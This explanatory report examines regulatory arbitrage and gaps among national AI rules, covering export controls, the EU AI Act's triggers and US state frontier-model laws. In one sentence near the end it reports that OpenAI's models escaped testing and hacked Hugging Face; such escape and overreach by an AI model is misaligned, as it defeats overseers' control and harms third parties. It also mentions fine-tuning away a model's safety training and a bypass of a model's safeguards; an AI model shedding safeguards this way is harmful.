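# Regulatory arbitrage and gaps between national AI rules

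## How AI models cross borders and how countries decide what to admit

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) models in one country, other companies alter them in a second, and people use them in a third. Each government writes rules for the steps that happen on its territory or affect its residents, but some steps may not be covered by any country's rules. A company may also arrange its business so that lighter rules apply to it, a practice lawyers call regulatory arbitrage.

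In a hypothetical case, a company in country A trains a language model and publishes it on the internet. A smaller firm in country B downloads the model, trains it further on its own data, removes its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and sells the result by subscription to customers in country C. Who could have inspected the model along the way?

Officials in A could have visited the data centre, read the test results and questioned the engineers if A's law gave them the right to, but the version that customers in C use did not exist yet. Officials in B could inspect the firm that made the changes, but not the original training data or the tests in A. They may not even have known that the model had arrived, since a download looks like any other internet traffic. Officials in C can buy a subscription and type in questions. If the seller has no office, staff or bank account in C, they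 may be able to do little more.

This sequence of training, modification, hosting and use is the model's chain. What a model is and the form in which it travels strongly affect how much of the chain anyone can inspect.

### Weights, compute and access

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and only in small part from instructions that a programmer wrote. Developers set the weights by training the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, estimates that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds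 of millions of dollars.

The usual measure of this effort is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps the chips perform, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 20,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second for 90 days perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Some regulators use such a figure as a threshold because they can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues note that training compute is becoming a weaker guide to a model's abilities. Developers now also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute.

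Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. A hospital group might use it to teach a general model to read radiology images, and someone else might use it to undo a model's safety training. It can be extremely cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its V3 model with the outputs of another of its models. Regulators who watch for large spending could therefore miss fine-tuning, which may take only a few rented machines, whereas the original training takes a data centre that officials could hardly overlook.

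Developers also choose how much of a model to hand over. Some release open weights, posting the file for anyone to download, run and alter. (Open weights are not quite open source, since most of these developers withhold the training data and training code.) Others keep the weights closed and run the model on servers they control. Customers then use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, without handing over the altered model. Running a model on servers for others to use is called hosting, and the host may be yet another company, in a fourth country.

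If the company in A had kept its weights closed, the firm in B would have needed an account to use the model. The company could then have logged what the firm did, refused the modification, or cut the firm off when complaints arrived from C. Officials in A could also have dealt with one company about all of it.

### What actually crosses the border

Chips are relatively easy to control because each has a maker, a buyer and a shipping address, and can only be in one place. The United States requires export licences for advanced chips. Under May 2026 guidance from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), this requirement depends partly on where the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters. But a company that cannot import chips can still rent them over the internet from a data centre in a third country. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November intended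 to bring such remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

A model's weights are stored as a file that can be copied. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. GitHub and Hugging Face, two websites where developers post such files, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers. But people who already have a copy keep it, and the developer cannot make them install a later safety fix.

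The US government once tried to put model weights under the same kind of control as chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a rule from the last days of the Biden administration covered both the sale of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights worldwide. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025.

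When someone in country C uses a closed model hosted in country A, only the question and the answer cross the border. US export law applies to technical information as well as to objects, whether an engineer or a model wrote the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains why the law is hard to enforce for model outputs. The drafters of these rules had in mind an engineer who emails a drawing to a known recipient. A model's user may be anonymous, can lie about being in Canada, and leaves little evidence that an outsider could find. Yet the need for a licence depends on the user's nationality and location. The same answer might go freely to a Canadian in Canada, require a licence for a South African living in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia.

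It is not even obvious who the exporter is. The foreign user only receives the information. The most defensible reading, according to Just Security, makes the exporter the company that built the model, runs it and let the user in, whether or not it wanted the model to have such knowledge. The problem already exists in an early form. The Law Reform Institute put plain questions, without any tricks to get around safeguards, to models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information on at least one category of military equipment that would probably need a licence. (Nobody built the equipment to find out whether the answers were right.)

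In June 2026 the US government treated access to a hosted model as an export. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US developer received an order on the afternoon of 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that the government was responding to a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and considered the bypass minor. The company could not check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that global access to Fable was back.

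A government can stop queries to a model if a company under its jurisdiction holds the weights. In this case it could not stop them selectively, so the ban on foreigners also cut off Americans. If Anthropic had published the weights, people could have kept running the model on their own hardware.

### Three regimes

An admissibility regime is a country's set of rules for deciding whether anyone may train, release, export, import or use a model there. A trigger is an act or fact that brings a model or its maker under such a regime, such as a sale, a shipment, a release or the size of a company. A gap between regimes exists when a step in the chain sets off no trigger in any country, or sets off several that each cover so little that no authority sees the whole.

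The rules people call "AI regulation" differ in how binding they are as well as in what they cover. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, places the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach", which contains no binding requirements, at one end of the range and the European Union's law, which carries financial penalties, at the other.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, mainly protects safety and fundamental rights. It applies when a company puts a model or an AI product on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere. The United States mainly protects national security, and its binding controls apply to exports, especially of chips. Its scheme for new models is voluntary. Under a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access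 to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services largely control what a model may tell the public. They apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China, and a service that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment.

If A is the United States, federal inspection of the first step depends on the developer's cooperation. The executive order creates no licensing requirement, and the testing it provides for concerns cyber capabilities. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework that followed also does not cover open models once their developers have released them. Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. The consultant Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" and that the question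 of Chinese models belongs in a separate negotiation over access and procurement. Some states add duties of their own. California's SB 53, for example, requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents.

Officials finalised that framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October it was still unclear which models it covered. Conner (2026) regards the voluntary scheme as a licensing system in practice, and asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to countries that did not build a model, because sharing lets them examine it before their residents start using it. Before launching Fable, for example, Anthropic worked with both the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government to attack the model's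 safeguards.

Most countries are in that position. Bengio and colleagues cite a count of notable models from 2024 in which 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish between "developer states", perhaps two to four of them, and "deployer states", nearly all the rest. A deployer state can write rules that apply to foreign developers, as the EU does, but a small one will struggle to enforce them because the people responsible and their assets are abroad. It can still regulate the businesses within its borders that use the model. In the schematic chain, C has a good deal of power if its residents encounter the model through a local bank or hospital, and much less if they subscribe directly from home.

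### Whether the gaps matter

According to Bengio and colleagues in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers build systems in one jurisdiction and customers use them in others, so harm may occur far from where the systems were trained. They write that without strong coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harms that cross borders and with firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules, which is regulatory arbitrage in a narrow sense. They add that some governments have far less capacity than others, and that incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective. Perboli, Simionato and Pratali, cited in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), also name regulatory arbitrage, alongside fragmented norms.

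The passage in the *International AI Safety Report* is thin evidence, since it gives no example of a firm that moved and no estimate of the harm that followed. It also describes the drawbacks of coordination. Countries give up some sovereignty and some freedom to fit rules to their own circumstances, and negotiations among governments with different priorities can drag on. If everyone adopts the same rules, nobody learns from trying different ones. Bengio and colleagues leave open where coordination is worth these drawbacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a more modest aim, in which countries may keep different rules as long as they attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

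Such gaps can add risk or only divide responsibility. Suppose a customer in C uses the altered model to break into a company's network. If the customer could have done the same with several other models, each properly supervised somewhere, the gap has mainly made it hard to settle who should answer for the damage, since the developer in A, the firm in B and the customer in C each did part of it. But if the firm in B gave the model an ability that no supervised model offered, at a step that no authority could inspect or stop, then governments could have prevented some of the harm by closing the gap.

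Bengio and colleagues describe a similar test for open-weight models. It considers marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. They consider marginal risk hard to estimate in practice, and warn that a series of releases can increase the danger substantially even if each adds an acceptably small amount.

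## Regulatory arbitrage, and what it is not

The standard example of regulatory arbitrage is a firm that relocates to escape strict rules. Lawyers use the term much more broadly, but disagree about how broadly. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces it to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation, and objects that some writers now apply it to every legal way of avoiding a rule. That usage would cover almost any company with competent legal advice.

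The law professor Victor Fleischer gave a narrower definition in a 2010 article, *Regulatory Arbitrage*. According to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), the rules sometimes treat a deal differently from what its economics would suggest, and the parties take advantage of this by changing the deal's form to lower their regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, retells one of Fleischer's examples. A company would do best to incorporate in Delaware, where its owners can control its managers at the lowest cost, but it incorporates in Bermuda to save tax and still makes the same things for the same customers.

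So the firm has to change something to reduce its regulatory burden, while its business stays roughly the same. The finance scholar Frank Partnoy, whom Pollman also quotes, leaves out the second condition and counts any transaction designed to profit from differences between laws. Fleischer's definition is more useful for AI because it excludes a company that escapes a rule by giving up the business the rule covers.

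The difference in law can also lie within one country. Following the legal scholar Annelise Riles, Pollman distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits different laws in different places, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits different legal labels for much the same activity. For example, the internet radio company Pandora bought a broadcast station to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

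### Evasion, avoision and competition between governments

Evasion, in the ordinary legal sense, means breaking the law. For example, a company evades a rule requiring its model to be assessed before sale if it secretly sells the model without the assessment.

Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for conduct that is not clearly either lawful avoidance or unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) counts conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for instance, some seed producers instead used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations. The resulting plants had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.

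The seed producers also meet Fleischer's definition, since they sold much the same product under lighter rules. The two ideas overlap, but arbitrage depends on whether the business has changed, while avoision depends on what the legislators wanted. Legislators' aims can be hard to establish. Yew and colleagues say the EU AI Act is meant both to promote innovation and to protect people, so a company accused of defeating one purpose can often say it was serving the other.

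Governments engage in regulatory competition when they offer rival rules in the hope of attracting companies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours light regulation, argues in *Regulatory Competition* that this gives businesses more choice and gives governments a reason to write cheaper and more efficient rules. Fleischer argues that arbitrage distorts this competition. A firm that moves its staff, servers and customers to a country has to live with that country's rules, as do the people who voted for them, but a firm that moves only its paperwork can pick one country's rules while people in another bear the consequences.

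### Three hard cases

An American lab that trains its models in the United States and sells access around the world may face very few rules, but it has not rearranged its operations, so this isn't arbitrage. Most leading developers are roughly in this position, given how many notable models come from the United States and China. A treaty that stopped every relocation would not change their position or close any gaps in the rules that apply to them. The case is less clear if the lab planned a training centre in Paris and dropped the plan because of the AI Act. Its motive would be the same as that of a firm that moved, but an outsider could hardly tell whether it stayed because of the rules or out of inertia.

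*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) reports that Apple and Meta both chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A firm that does this loses its European users, at least for that product, which changes the economics a great deal. It has left the market, and a strict rule can properly have that result. It would be closer to arbitrage if the firm kept those users by another route, such as licensing the model to a foreign reseller that served them.

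A firm that moves only its training runs fits the definition best. Lancieri and colleagues compare this move to Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the copyright defence of fair use, and showed short extracts to readers in Europe. Because the copying happened elsewhere, EU copyright law did not apply to it. AI developers may have a similar option. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer could therefore train abroad, keep its engineers and customers in Europe, and argue that EU copyright law does not apply to the copying.

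Even here, whether the move is arbitrage depends on the firm's motive. If it moved its training to get cheap electricity, the lighter copyright rules were a bonus. In a 2025 response to a UK government consultation, OpenAI said companies decide where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". When reasons are this mixed, it may be impossible to say how much of a move is arbitrage.

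### A game with three moves

Lancieri and colleagues describe the contest between governments and companies as a game. They use "evasion" unusually, to mean moving an activity from one country to another with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the first. Most lawyers would call that jurisdictional arbitrage, and it need not break any law.

The government acts first, by either regulating a new technology or leaving it alone. If it regulates, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has police and inspectors and can enforce rules most easily.

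Companies then comply, evade or withdraw, depending on how burdensome the rule is and how the product reaches customers. A car maker that moved its factory abroad would still have to bring the cars in through a port, where officials could seize them, but an online casino could serve the same customers from abroad over the internet.

In the last move, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities did the latter when they began to prosecute foreign cartels that raised prices at home. The US Congress did the same in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe to the FBI. The act requires American companies to hand over data covered by a warrant, wherever the data is stored.

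The game between regulators and companies can end with no regulation, with compliance, with a mixture of compliance and evasion, or with companies leaving the market. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare even among digital firms, though they offer no count. They think this is partly because companies are reluctant to pay for a relocation that an amendment to the law could soon make worthless. The EU's AI rules were written from the start to cover foreign companies that serve the EU market, so moving the head office achieves little by itself.

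Other governments may encourage arbitrage, because a country with light rules can collect jobs and exports from the companies it attracts while people elsewhere bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues say this happened in Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and then had a strong reason to keep them happy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. But divergent rules also cost companies money, because making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making several national versions.

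The result depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies need a single product. Where adapting a product is cheap and governments tolerate some arbitrage, many local regimes can coexist, as they do in consumer protection. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold call this "benign fragmentation" in a summary for the website ProMarket. Where divergence becomes expensive, governments may harmonise their rules, as many partly did in merger control. One large market may instead set the standard for everyone. Or each country may insist on its own rules whatever the cost, and companies then build separate products or leave, as Google and Meta did in China.

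They expect fragmentation for AI, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security. The model contains no payoffs or data, so this forecast is a judgement about politics. It is plausible, but the game is equally compatible with a different result.

### When moving pays

Fleischer calls arbitrage rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For an AI developer, the condition can be written out as follows:

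compliance cost saved > relocation cost + profit lost with the market + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. According to estimates gathered by Yew and colleagues, bringing a system or model into compliance with the EU AI Act may cost as much as €400,000 or, on another estimate, add as much as 17% to development costs. Fines under the Act go up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

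Suppose a European developer spends €500 million on a model and has global revenue of €10 billion. Compliance at 17% of the model's cost would come to €85 million, and the maximum fine, at 7% of revenue, would be €700 million. The remaining figures are invented. Moving the headquarters costs €50 million, EU customers bring in €300 million of profit over the model's life, and ignoring the Act carries a 10% chance of the maximum fine. Training abroad costs an extra €5 million, saves €20 million in copyright-related work, and carries a 1% chance of the same fine because the law is unsettled.

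| What the developer does (€ million) | Compliance saved | Relocation | Lost profit | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters, still sells in the EU and complies | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Moves its headquarters and gives up the EU market | 85 | 50 | 300 | 0 | −265 |
| Moves its headquarters, sells in the EU and ignores the Act | 85 | 50 | 0 | 70 | −35 |
| Moves only its training runs and still sells in the EU | 20 | 5 | 0 | 7 | +8 |

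Only the last option is profitable, and it is the only one that is clearly arbitrage. Ignoring the Act is lawbreaking, and whether it pays depends on enforcement. Ignoring it would break even if the chance of the maximum fine fell to 5%. If the chance stayed at 10% but the fine were 3% of revenue, ignoring it would make a profit of €5 million.

The result depends heavily on the compliance estimate. Under the other estimate, complying costs €400,000 in total, and no move in the table is worth making, not even moving the training runs. For this developer, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, and both are forecasts and upper limits. Claims that AI regulation will or won't drive companies away therefore rely on a compliance cost that nobody has measured well.

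The condition also omits constraints on arbitrage. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists those that Fleischer identified: legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, as well as transaction costs. Pollman adds that laws come in bundles. A company that moves to another country for its AI rules also gets that country's courts, investors and labour market, and the company's best engineers may refuse to move. A company can also lose public goodwill if its arbitrage is conspicuous.

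These constraints are weaker when a company can change which law applies without moving its staff. Before the EU's data protection law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would be responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users, which put those users under less strict privacy law. A regulator looking for arbitrage in AI should probably watch contracts and server locations more closely than office relocations.

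### The pull of a large market and the threat to leave

The largest figure in the example is the €300 million of profit from EU customers. Profit like this gives companies a reason to accept strict rules, and sometimes to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. According to Lancieri and colleagues, it occurs when a large jurisdiction that can enforce its rules regulates a product that companies would rather not make in several versions. After the EU required USB-C charging ports, for example, Apple put them on its new iPhones worldwide, although it could have kept its own connector elsewhere.

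Lancieri and colleagues doubt that this will happen with AI, because other governments care too much about the technology to let Brussels set the rules. Whether it happens may also depend on the kind of rule. A developer can switch off a feature for Europeans or give them a different version, so a rule about product features won't necessarily spread. But it can't cheaply train a second €500 million model on different data, so a rule about training is more likely to shape the model that everyone gets, provided the rule covers training abroad.

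A company can benefit from threatening to leave a jurisdiction even when leaving would not be profitable. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and politicians use the fear of losing talent and capital as an argument against oversight. For example, OpenAI warned in a submission to the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Technology companies similarly warned that a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children would push investment and even headquarters out of the state, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

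Some statements that people cite as evidence that companies are fleeing regulation are about something else. Anthropic warned the US government that a shortage of energy might force American developers to relocate overseas. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the survey covered founders in general, and the group's evidence to Parliament focused on capital and skilled staff. Abiri also cites Bradford's work, which attributes Europe's lag in technology more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than to digital regulation.

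Abiri's case has weak spots too. As early evidence about AI regulation, it cites a survey about digital assets, in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. Much of the other evidence comes from car emissions, medicines and British financial technology. One of the AI examples supports the other side. Baidu, a Chinese developer, didn't leave, but it held back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment, which is a long delay in this industry. A company's threat may also be partly true even if the company exaggerates it.

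Developers have also asked for stricter rules at home. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state AI safety law it had earlier opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the request came after OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face. Two months later Anthropic told the state's governor that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*.

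What companies say about regulation, whether for or against it, is poor evidence of what they will do. A company may ask for more regulation for commercial reasons and still plan to move elsewhere to avoid it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. New rules might burden those rivals more.

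### Who has moved

Nobody appears to have documented a developer of advanced AI moving to another country because of safety rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers might do so but gives no examples. Yew and colleagues looked for avoision under the AI Act, found little documentation of it, and relied largely on precedents from other fields.

The nearest candidate is Palantir, an American data-analytics company that sells AI software to governments and businesses. In February 2026 it announced that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. Colorado had passed a law in 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs and health care. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) reports that Palantir had named the law in securities filings as a possible burden on its business.

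That is suggestive, but Palantir stayed in the United States, and the law concerned discrimination, not dangerous capabilities. The company did not answer when the Miami Herald (2026) asked why it had moved. It may have had other reasons, such as the local protests over its work for immigration authorities that The Colorado Sun (2026) describes. It is also unclear how much of the company moved. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) found that the new "principal executive offices" were, at least at first, in a shared office building.

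Claims of a wider exodus from Colorado are even weaker. A chamber of commerce report listed 98 companies that had left or chosen another state, but its count began in 2019, five years before the legislature passed the AI law. The governor said that far more companies were arriving than leaving. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, called the relocation threats "a scare tactic". Legislators were nonetheless rewriting the law, so the threats may have worked even if no company intended to leave.

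The Dutch communications-software company Bird said it was leaving Europe because the region lacked the environment it needed to innovate in AI. heise online's *Bird leaves EU* reports that it was unclear which regulations Bird's chief executive meant, or whether the AI Act affected the company's technology. He also complained that skilled staff were hard to recruit. Bird planned to continue paying tax in the Netherlands and to keep an office in Lithuania.

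The lack of cases is evidence against a mass flight from regulation, but weaker evidence against partial moves. A headquarters move makes the news, while a developer can rent servers in another country without telling anyone why. Many companies have also had little reason to move, because the AI Act was not due to take full effect until 2027.

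## What brings a model under a country's rules

AI rules mostly depend on factors such as where a model's users are, what crosses a border or how large the developer is. Moving a server or head office gets a company out of a rule only if the rule depends on its location. A model can fall under several regimes at once or under none.

### The European Union: reaching the market

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, but it isn't yet a product. A system is something people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it often contains a model that another company built.

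Article 2 sets out whom the Act covers. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy with the changes marked, shows that they left the main triggers alone. The Act applies to:

- providers that place a model or a system on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based
- deployers in the EU, meaning organisations or people who use a system under their own authority
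- providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone in the EU uses their system's output.

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using it itself in the EU.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list many ways to place a model on the market, including offering it through an API, a cloud service or a phone app, copying it onto a customer's own computers, and posting the weights for anyone to download. When the weights are posted, the provider is the developer that uploaded them, not the website that stores them. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission enforces these rules and will follow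 its own reading unless the EU's Court of Justice corrects it.

A provider's duties then depend on the model. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching these duties since 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

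The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Training a model, even in the EU, therefore doesn't by itself bring it under the Act, although a developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. But the duties that come with a release still affect training, because a developer can't document a training run unless it kept records at the time.

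Only the rule on placing on the market applies to a model by itself. The rules on putting into service, deployers and output apply to systems. Suppose an American software firm builds a report-writing tool on another company's model and sells it only in the United States, and one of its customers sends a report to a client in Milan. As worded, the output rule covers the firm and its customer but not the model's developer, which supplied nothing to the EU.

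The output rule also imposes few duties so far. The heaviest, for high-risk uses such as hiring, now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for this purpose and systems from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images because the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Although legislators wanted to stop these systems outright, a provider breaks the ban by placing one on the market or putting it into service, and developing the technical ability, including through training, remains lawful.

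### When the developer is abroad

A foreign developer must appoint a representative established in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has met its obligations, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and responds to the authorities. This gives officials a contact in the EU, but not access to the developer's engineers, servers or money.

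If the representative thinks the developer is breaking the rules, it has to resign and explain why to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The authorities then lose their contact in the EU just as they learn of the problem.

Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't need a representative in the EU if they don't make money from the model and publish enough about it. They are also exempt from most of the documentation requirements, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the developer is abroad, EU officials may therefore have no one in the EU against whom they can enforce these remaining requirements.

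A developer can also try to avoid EU rules by telling Europeans not to use its model. Suppose a Canadian developer supplies a model to a Canadian software company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Spain. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer normally becomes the model's provider once the app reaches Spain, even if it never dealt with a European customer. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the software company becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

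The exclusion moves the duties to the software company, which didn't train the model and can't describe training data it never saw. If the developer won't help, the company's honest choices are to use another model or leave Spain. The guidelines don't settle whether a line in a licence is a clear enough exclusion, or whether the developer must also block European downloads.

The rule also applies only if somebody builds the model into a system. Suppose the developer's licence excludes the EU, but a student in Madrid ignores it and runs the model at home for fun. On this reading, neither has any duties under the Act, because the developer has excluded the EU and the student's private use is exempt.

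### Putting something between the model and Europe

Yew and colleagues suggest ways a firm might keep its European income while arguing that its AI never reached Europe. These are hypotheses with precedents in other fields, not documented cases.

A firm could try to avoid the EU's rules by running its model outside the EU and having an employee there use the output to make a decision that affects someone in the EU. For example, a model in India might score a Belgian's loan application, and a clerk in India might refuse the loan after reading the score. The firm would argue that the clerk's decision reached Belgium, but the AI system's output did not.

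Conventional software could do the same job. In an example from Yew and colleagues, several models outside the EU label the speech, pictures and sound in a video. A conventional program then uses fixed rules to merge the labels into a single tag, and only the tag goes to the EU, where people use it to search for videos.

The Act's drafters anticipated some of this. Recital 22, part of the explanatory text before the articles, extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", partly to prevent circumvention. It gives the example of an EU company that hires a contractor abroad, which runs a high-risk system there and sends back the results. Yew and colleagues acknowledge the recital but reply that a human intermediary could still cast doubt on whether an AI system produced the output.

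That reply is stronger for the clerk than for the tags, because a program that merges labels by fixed rules exercises no judgement. Even for the clerk, much should depend on whether he ever disagrees with the score. In a 2023 data protection case before the Court of Justice, the German credit agency SCHUFA made a similar argument, that it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score could count as an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, partly because the other reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The ruling concerned a different statute, but a firm that planned to rely on a clerk in India would have to take it into account.

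Recital 22 can also help a foreign firm. Article 2 requires only that someone in the EU uses the output, while the recital refers to output *intended* for use there. The American software firm whose customer sent a report to Milan could cite the recital in its defence. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals don't create duties of their own, so it is hard to say how a court would resolve the difference.

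A firm using a human wrapper might go further and argue that it has no AI system at all. The AI Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, and the firm could claim that a machine that only advises a person has none. Yew and colleagues point to American medical devices, where firms may be able to avoid some regulation by having a professional review the output. The argument looks weak under the AI Act because the Act's definition expressly lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system.

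For deployers, placing servers abroad looks like an even weaker way to escape the Act. The Act covers deployers established or located in the EU, so it still applies to a Dutch bank that rents servers in Virginia. In the main precedent that Yew and colleagues cite, plaintiffs sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, and Google argued that the relevant conduct had happened on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Server location matters more for training, since EU copyright law may not cover copying that happens abroad.

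A firm might also try to avoid the Act by calling its work research. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Yew and colleagues note that the exemption doesn't clearly exclude companies' own research. They compare this to Japan's whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international rules. The exemption is less useful to a company that wants to sell the model, because research is then no longer the sole purpose.

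### The United States: exports and large developers

US export controls depend on what an item is, where it is going and who will receive it. Exporters can look up most of this in advance for chips, but often can't for models. Since the Biden administration's rule on model weights ended, the notable control on models has been the June 2026 order against Anthropic. It brought two models that were on no published list under export control in an afternoon. The limits lasted 18 days. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted them on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns.

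The export regulations generally don't apply to software and technology that someone has already made public. A developer may therefore need a licence to let one foreign engineer use a closed model, but usually doesn't need one to post an open model online for the whole world. Export controls also don't apply when an American downloads a Chinese model, because that is an import.

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), but California, New York and Illinois have. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

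New York's law, the RAISE Act, has the most clearly stated trigger. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*, it applies if all of these are true:

- the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue
- it trains, or has someone start training, a model with more than 10^26 operations
- someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York.

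California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same two figures, but also puts some lighter duties on developers with less revenue. New York's legislators harmonised their law with California's, so that developers in both states publish their plans for managing risk and report safety incidents to state officials (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

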